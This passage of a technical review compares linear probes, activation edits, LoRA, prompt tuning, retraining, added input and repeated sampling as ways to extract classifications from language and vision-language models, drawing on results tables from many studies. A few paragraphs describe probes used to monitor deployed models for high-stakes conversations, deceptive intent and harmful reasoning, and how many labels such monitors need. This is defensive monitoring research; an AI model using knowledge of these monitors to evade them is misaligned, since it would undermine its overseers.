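The linear edit came within 0.9 points of full retraining on average. It beat LoRA on the two smaller models while training about a tenth as many parameters, but LoRA did better on the 4-billion-parameter model.

Some differences were larger than the averages suggest. With Qwen, the edit was 3.1 points behind full retraining on ListOps and 2.4 behind on WinoGrande. Matching full retraining also means little where retraining barely beat guessing. Gemma scored 51.4% on WinoGrande after full retraining, and guessing would score 50%.

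Perhaps more surprisingly, the trained vectors came within 5 points of full retraining on average, even though they amount to about 0.003% of the model's size and add the same vector after a given block for every input. On BoolQ with Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 91.7%, compared with 91.6% for full retraining. The larger model apparently already had the features it needed for that task and only had to use them differently. On ListOps, which requires a nested calculation, the vectors were 11.8 points behind full retraining with Qwen.

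The edits also worked with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. On grade-school maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 10.2% to about 84%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA. The starting score is oddly low for a model already trained on mathematical reasoning, so much of the improvement may be in how it finished or formatted its answers.

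These results don't show that an edit beats a probe, because Adila and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the unedited states. BoolQ would have been well suited to training one, since every answer is yes or no.

The researchers also trained LoRA and an edit together. The two methods tended to learn the same changes, so they forced the edit's output directions to be perpendicular to LoRA's. They report that this joint method beat either method alone by up to 3.8 points. That figure appears to come from BoolQ with Llama 3.2 1B, where the joint method scored 88.5% and LoRA 84.7%. But the joint method had nearly twice as many trained numbers as that LoRA, and a LoRA slightly larger than the joint method scored 88.4%.

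Across nine combinations of model and task, the joint method beat the larger LoRA five times, by at most 0.6 points. It tied once and lost three times, once by 5 points. These scores provide little evidence for the theory that the two kinds of change complement each other, though it may still be correct.

### The limits of prompt tuning

Prompt tuning also leaves the weights unchanged. It trains a set of input vectors, called a soft prompt, and puts them before every input. Genewein, Li and colleagues found a simple task where prompt tuning fails and retraining the weights succeeds (*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, 2025).

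They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin with its own probability of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), and well-trained networks come close to it. They then adapted the networks to a new task where every coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both kinds equally common.

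A prompt made of real flips can only add to the counts of heads and tails. The table shows the ideal probability of heads after a run of heads, for someone who knows there are two kinds of coin and for someone who thinks any kind of coin is possible.

| Heads seen, with no tails | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of coin | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Any coin, no prompt | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
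| Any coin, after a prompt of 3 heads and 3 tails | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The two-coin predictor learns quickly and then levels off at 0.80. The other predictor overshoots without a prompt and learns too slowly with a balanced one, because its beliefs about the coin can have only one peak. A prompt can move that peak, but the task needs two, at 20% and 80%.

Soft prompts aren't limited to real flips, so this argument doesn't strictly apply to them. They improved predictions, but neither 6 nor 25 vectors reached the ideal. Full retraining did, and so did LoRA on the transformer. When the target was a single coin with a 20% chance of heads, 6 soft vectors were enough, but the best 6 real flips were not.

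A soft prompt couldn't make the network predict as if only two coins existed, even though the network's states appear to contain the information needed to tell which coin is in use. Genewein and colleagues found that the two main directions in the networks' states followed the number of flips and the ratio of heads to tails. The best guess about the coin depends only on whether heads outnumber tails, so a probe could probably identify it.

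In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove a limit that does cover soft prompts, for a transformer with one layer. They construct two examples that end in the same token but require different outputs at that token. For example i, let aᵢ be the attention output without a prompt, and let p be the output if the last token attended only to the prompt. With the prompt in place, attention outputs a mixture

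λᵢaᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)p

where λᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The vector p is the same in both examples, because the prompt and the last token are the same. A longer prompt changes p and the mixing weights, but can't supply a separate p for each example.

If only one mixture, rᵢ, can produce each required output, then p must lie on the line from a₁ through r₁, beyond r₁, and also on the line from a₂ through r₂. In a space of many dimensions, two such lines usually don't meet, and Wang and colleagues choose examples for which they don't. A retrained MLP avoids the problem by mapping the two different attention outputs to whatever the task requires. In an experiment with vectors of ten numbers, longer prompts stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while retraining the MLP brought it almost to zero.

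This is a fairly weak limit for classification, because the theorem requires exact output vectors and a classifier only has to put each case on the correct side of a threshold. The theorem also covers only one layer. For deeper models, Wang and colleagues prove a limit under conditions that make the whole network invertible. Under those conditions, no prompt can make two different inputs produce exactly the same output, but a classifier doesn't need identical outputs for cases in the same class.

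But they also construct a transformer and prove that, with the right prompt, it can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. It works like an enormous lookup table, with the prompt choosing the entry. Ordinary training wouldn't produce such a network, but its existence means that any limit on prompts depends on the particular frozen weights.

### Retraining against frozen probes

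The sketch experiment by Liang and colleagues offers the most useful direct comparison. They trained LoRA and a linear probe on the same 400 pairs of shapes, 50 for each relation, and repeated this with three random samples. The last column shows a probe trained on a much larger set, with up to 15,000 pairs per relation before the test split. All scores are macro-F1 on 2,000 held-out pairs.

| Model | Answers without training | Probe, 400 labels | LoRA, 400 labels | Probe, large training set |
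|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.089 | 0.611 | 0.637 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.141 | 0.627 | 0.680 | 0.716 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.129 | 0.624 | 0.699 | 0.716 |

With the same number of labels, LoRA outscored the probes in all three models, by 0.026 to 0.075. The standard deviations across samples ranged from 0.006 to 0.022, so the lead looks real in Llama and OLMo but is less certain in Qwen. LoRA still scored below the better-trained probes, which are closer to the probe ceiling. It made better use of few labels, but this doesn't show that the frozen states lacked anything. Liang and colleagues didn't train LoRA on the large set, which would have tested more directly whether retraining can beat that ceiling.

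Luo and colleagues compared how well the methods judge whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. They used four datasets, each with 2,000 items for fitting and 2,000 for testing, and half the items in each were answerable. Their fixed direction was a difference of means, which they used only to score the unedited states of Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained an edit network and LoRA to make the same judgement. They fitted each method on one dataset, then tested it on new items from that dataset and on the other three.

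| Method | Accuracy, same dataset | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Edit network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |

On familiar data, LoRA beat the fixed direction by almost 9 points on average and by 15 on a curated version of MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. On new datasets, LoRA did worse than asking the model, while the fixed direction lost only about 2 points. The pattern was much the same in three other models.

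The comparison on familiar data overstates the advantage of retraining, because a difference of means is a weak probe. In the truthfulness tests described earlier, its AUROC was far below that of the best linear probe. A tuned probe with the same labels might have closed some or most of the 9-point gap.

The comparison on new datasets is unfair to LoRA in a different way. Luo and colleagues reset the fixed direction's threshold for each dataset to the median score of unlabelled items, which works well because they knew that exactly half the items were answerable. They didn't adjust the thresholds for LoRA or the edit network. Some of the drop in those methods' performance could therefore come from a misplaced threshold, with their ranking of the items largely intact. Setting LoRA's threshold to its own median score or reporting its AUROC on the new datasets would have tested this.

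The amount of fitting may also matter more than whether the weights change. Luo and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the same kind of labels. In a test that scored answering and abstaining together, it led or tied on familiar data. When trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, it scored lower than a fixed direction from the same three datasets, with 79.7% against 82.7% on SQuAD 2.0 and 68.7% against 72.1% on RepLiQA. A method that fits its training data closely can learn patterns specific to that data, whether or not it changes the model's weights.

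Researchers had already seen a similar trade-off in image models. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full retraining with linear probes on ten datasets. Retraining was about 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar kinds of image and about 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

They attribute the damage to the new output layer, which usually has random weights when retraining begins. The earlier layers adjust to this poor output layer, but mainly in ways that affect inputs like the training examples. Features of other inputs change less, so the finished output layer fits them poorly. Kumar and colleagues reduced the damage by fitting a linear probe before retraining the whole model, which improved accuracy on both kinds of image. Refitting only the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, avoids this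 distortion because the features stay fixed.

### Probes before and after retraining

Retraining can make an old probe perform worse without removing the information it relied on. Luo and colleagues used LoRA to train the model to choose the better explanation in αNLI, then used their old direction, unchanged, to detect texts that lacked the information needed to answer. They also trained a map from the new states back to the original ones, as they had done for edits. The table gives the direction's AUROC.

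| Model and test | Before LoRA | After LoRA | After LoRA, with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, αNLI | 0.962 | 0.811 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HellaSwag | 0.919 | 0.784 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, αNLI | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.974 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HellaSwag | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.893 |

In the smaller model, the AUROC on αNLI fell by 15 points, and the map restored all 15. As with the edits, the information had moved, so someone who kept using the old direction could have wrongly concluded that retraining had erased it. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retraining barely affected the direction, and the map slightly worsened its score on HellaSwag.

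These scores are for a judgement that LoRA wasn't trained to make. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA may have taught their models to report relations they already represented, or may have changed the representations themselves. To help explain the improvement on the task LoRA is trained on, researchers could train new probes on both versions of the model, with the same large set of labels and the same choice of layers. If the two probes scored about the same, LoRA had probably connected existing features to the output. A clearly higher score after retraining would mean that the new weights had made the relations easier to separate.

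## More labels, more input and more computation

When a retrained model beats a probe, the lead may come more from the training data than from the new weights. More data can mean more labels or more input. More labels bring a probe's score closer to the limit set by the frozen representations. In retraining, labels can also change the representations and move that limit. More input, such as a second document about the same patient, adds information about the case and can raise the limit for every classifier. With more computation, the model processes the same input for longer without new labels, for example by writing out its reasoning, and may reach conclusions that a probe can't read from a single pass.

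### Labels for probes

Developers increasingly use probes to monitor deployed models because probes take little computation to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reviews work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. The number of labels a probe needs therefore matters in practice.

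*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes of Gemma 3 27B on 10 to 590 labelled conversations written by other language models. The ceilings in the table come from the same kind of probe, trained on some conversations from the evaluation sets and tested on others. A curve counts as level once doubling the number of labels raises AUROC by no more than 0.01.

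| What the probe detects | Estimated ceiling (AUROC) | Labels until the curve is level | Labels for half the gain (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.981 | 110–170 | 22 |
| Replies that could injure someone | at least 0.984 | 110–350 in three of four curves | 22 |
| Replies that follow the instruction | 0.980 | 350 or more | 164 |

The last column comes from fitting each learning curve with

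A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where n is the number of labels, L the starting score, U the score the curve is heading for, k its steepness and m the number of labels that gives half the gain. If k is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes 9m labels, or about 200 for the first two concepts and 1,500 for the third.

The instruction probes mainly lacked variety in their training examples. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without good reason, contradicting a source or embellishing a text. Probes trained on one kind of failure needed about 11 labels to reach half their gain on that kind, only slightly more than the 7 needed for the other two concepts. But they scored only 0.80 on the other kinds of failure, while probes for high-stakes situations scored 0.98 in the same test.

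The labels also have to resemble the test cases. When the models that wrote the training conversations knew only the concept, and not what the test sets contained, the instruction probes averaged 0.71 with 590 labels. That is 0.27 below the estimated ceiling, so an edit that beat such a probe would prove very little. (The ceiling may be slightly flattering, since a probe trained on a test set's own distribution can learn quirks of how researchers built it.)

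In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied monitors trained on thousands of ordinary examples and very few bad ones. With 1 to 10 spam emails, training on 1,750 legitimate emails instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the extra legitimate ones made no difference. Adding spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but large amounts of this generated spam made the probes worse.

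The experiment used only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. The model's yes-or-no answers were therefore right on every test email, so a probe could at best match them. The probes' errors must come from too few labels or a poor way of reading the model's states, because the model could identify this spam.

### Why vision-language models misname images

Image classification lets us compare probing and retraining using far more labels. A vision-language model passes an image through a vision encoder, converts the result with a small network called a projector, and feeds it to a language model together with the text. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA1.5-7B, which uses a CLIP encoder, on four datasets.

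| Method | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers | 22.8% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| Best scoring of class names | 47.6% | 26.8% | 48.8% | 85.6% |
| Linear probe, last layer | 77.1% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 97.3% |
| Linear probe, vision encoder | 85.2% | 98.6% | 91.5% | 97.6% |
| Projector retrained | 85.7% | 97.6% | 90.4% | 97.5% |

For the second row, Zhang and colleagues had the model score every class name and picked the highest:

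t · P(name | image, prompt) + (1 − t) · P(name | prompt)

The second term is the same for every image. When t is above 1, it subtracts a fixed amount from each name's score, and the amount is larger for names that the model scores highly regardless of the image. This is the many-class equivalent of moving a threshold. On ImageNet, choosing only among valid names raised accuracy from 22.8% to 35.3%, and the correction raised it further to 47.6%. Together, the two changes closed slightly less than half of the gap to the last-layer probe.

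Retraining the projector beat the last-layer probe by 8.6 points on ImageNet. But a linear probe of the same system's vision encoder came within half a point of the retrained model there and beat it on the other three datasets, so the last layer was a poor place to read the class. In a second model, BLIP2-2.7B, retraining reached 88.0% on ImageNet, compared with 86.5% for the encoder probe. That lead is too large to be chance on 50,000 images, though a nonlinear probe might close it.

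The language model's weights stayed fixed while the projector was trained, so the new projector worked much like an edit network at the language model's input. The frozen language layers could accurately distinguish a thousand classes once the projector gave them suitable input.

Zhang and colleagues trace the original failure to LLaVA's training data. The model named 82.7% of images correctly for classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in that data, and 3.0% for classes that appeared fewer than 10 times. The encoder's accuracy was unrelated to class frequency, so the rare classes weren't harder to tell apart visually. Retraining LLaVA on ImageNet removed the relation between frequency and accuracy. Training on captions that contained the class name, instead of on classification exercises, still gave 92.0% accuracy on Flowers and 85.4% on Cars.

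The size of the gap depends on the scoring, which required the exact class name. A model that wrote "car" for a particular make and model would be marked wrong, and models are most likely to write common names like this. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. Still, the last two rows of the table suggest that retraining mostly taught the model to output what a probe could have learned from the same labels.

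### Later studies of vision-language models

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between two images. The models' answers were often near chance, while probes at every layer did about as well as the vision encoder. Prompt tuning helped only a little, with diminishing gains after one to five trained vectors.

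*Hidden in plain sight* found that retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the projector, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that retraining the projector was enough. The tasks may explain the difference. To name an object, a model must link visual features to a word, and a projector can help with that. Matching points requires the model to compare parts of an image, which the language layers may not have been doing.

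*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with probes of the encoder, the projector and the language model's output. Accuracy dropped mostly at the final answer. On spatial questions, however, the answers were right more often than the probes of the intermediate states, so the layers after a probe can evidently do useful computation.

*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) tested this directly on abstract visual puzzles. The ceiling is the accuracy of a linear classifier on the image embeddings before the language model processes them. Most models' answers did not beat it. A few models' answers did, either because later layers made the classes easier to separate or because the models combined the features nonlinearly. A linear probe of a later layer could also benefit from the easier separation, but not necessarily from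 the nonlinear combination. Models beat the original ceiling by a significant margin after further training that reshaped the representations.

The language layers can also make up for weak visual representations. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) disabled self-attention to reduce the context in these representations, and the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

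### More input

A new document or measurement Z adds I(Y; Z | X) bits of information about the label Y beyond what the original input X provides. If X is a patient's message, a summary of it adds no information because it depends only on X, but a blood test can raise the limit on how well Y can be predicted.

Suppose 30% of patients who send a particular message are in danger, and the message doesn't show which ones. Calling everyone safe is right 70% of the time. No probe, edit or retrained model can do better from the message alone, however many labels it has. If the patients also take a test that gives the correct result for 90% of those in danger and 90% of the others, following the test is right 90% of the time, and the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

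In the logic experiment, probes did much better when the input included the premises as well as the conclusion. Similarly, only more input could help with the texts in Luo and colleagues' tests that lacked the information needed to answer.

Zhang and colleagues give a less clear-cut example. They wrote multiple-choice questions about pictured objects, such as where a guinea pig comes from. LLaVA answered about 38% correctly from the image and 55.9% when given the object's name. The name is new input for the language model, but people can usually work it out from the picture, so much of the gain came from information that the image contained but LLaVA couldn't use.

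Removing input can even improve accuracy. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) masked parts of the image to highlight the regions that the model's deeper layers attended to. This raised accuracy in several families of vision-language models without any training. Masking can't add information about the label, so it must have made the existing evidence easier for the frozen model to use.

### More computation on the same input

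A frozen model can write out intermediate steps, and each step then becomes input for another pass through all the layers. It can also answer the same question several times with some randomness. The extra text depends only on the input, the weights and random numbers unrelated to the label, so the data processing inequality still applies and any gain has to be in usable information.

Parity shows how large that gain could be. Suppose a model's layers can compute the XOR of two bits but not the parity of five in one pass. Given the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the model can write the running parity 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, which takes only one XOR per new number. A linear probe of the prompt might score at chance even if the written answer is always right.

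Recalling facts about a pictured object has a similar structure. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue that a vision-language model has to form a representation of the object before it can recall the fact. If the first step finishes in a late layer, few layers remain for the second. If the model wrote the object's name first, it could recall the fact in a new pass with the name as input.

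But longer reasoning doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues added "let's think step by step" to a prompt that listed the flower names, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 10.2% to 18.1%, still far below the last-layer probe's 96.2%. BLIP2's accuracy fell from 14.2% to 8.5%. Neither model seems to have linked the flowers to their names reliably enough for more text to help.

### Voting on medical questions

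The medical-exam study by Liu is a useful test of repeated sampling, because fixed steering vectors had produced no reliable gain on the same questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question ten times, and the most common answer won. If x is the question, a an answer and r a written chain of reasoning, the chance of each answer is

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

A single run follows one chain. The vote estimates which answer is most likely over all the chains that the model might write.

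Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model has, right or wrong. With two options and 11 independent answers, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each answer is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each answer is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore improves overall accuracy only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong on enough questions.

On the 1,273 test questions, voting reached 72.7% accuracy, a gain of 7.4 points. The exact gain is uncertain, because single-answer accuracy varied from 64.0% to 68.9% across runs and prompt formats. A small edit network that Liu trained gained 2.8 points. The kind of extra computation matters, because asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

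Liu also measured how well different signals predict whether an answer is right.

| Signal | AUROC | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.804 | Not stated |
| Probe of a finished answer | 0.716 | Held-out answers to training questions, half of them right |
| The same probe | 0.610 | Test questions, with less random answers |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.635 | Test questions, with a different prompt |
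| Best of five simple uncertainty measures | 0.569 | Test questions |

Comparing 0.804 with 0.610 probably exaggerates the advantage of sampling. The probe's score fell from 0.716 to 0.610 when the questions, the randomness of the answers and the share of right answers all changed, and the score for agreement might have fallen too. Comparing 0.804 with 0.716 may be fairer, since Liu reports the 0.804 alongside results on training questions. Agreement probably predicts correctness better than the probe, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

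The probe also had more information than the prompt alone provides, because its input was the hidden state at the end of a finished answer. It predicted whether that answer was right, not which medical option was right. To test whether voting is more accurate than the best probe of the prompt's hidden states, researchers would have to train probes on those states to choose among the options, using the 10,178 training questions.

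### Probes of the longer run

A probe of the extra computation can do much better than a probe of the prompt alone. For a single run, a linear probe can in principle always match the model, because a linear probe of the final state just before the answer can copy the model's preferred option, as it could copy the YES-minus-NO margin. In the parity example, the probe would read the last running total.

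A vote combines several runs, so a probe of one run may not be able to match it. For a fairer comparison, Liu used the probe to score several finished answers and pick the best.

| Answers per question | Majority vote | Probe picks one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 70.7% |

The probe was about as accurate as voting with three and five answers and 2 points less accurate with ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Its accuracy barely changed as the number of answers grew. A larger set of answers is more likely to include a right one, but also more likely to include a wrong one that an imperfect probe scores higher. Combining the votes with the probe's scores might work better than using either alone.

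A perfect judge could have picked a right answer on 94.2% of the questions. That is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because ten random guesses among five options would include the right one 89% of the time.

A probe can also score a model's written reasoning repeatedly as the model produces it. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a classifier that uses these successive scores to detect harmful content. The classifier's performance rose steeply up to a few thousand training examples and then almost levelled off. Classifying from a series of scores can therefore require many more labels than the few dozen that gave Checkervarty's probes half their gain on the easier concepts.
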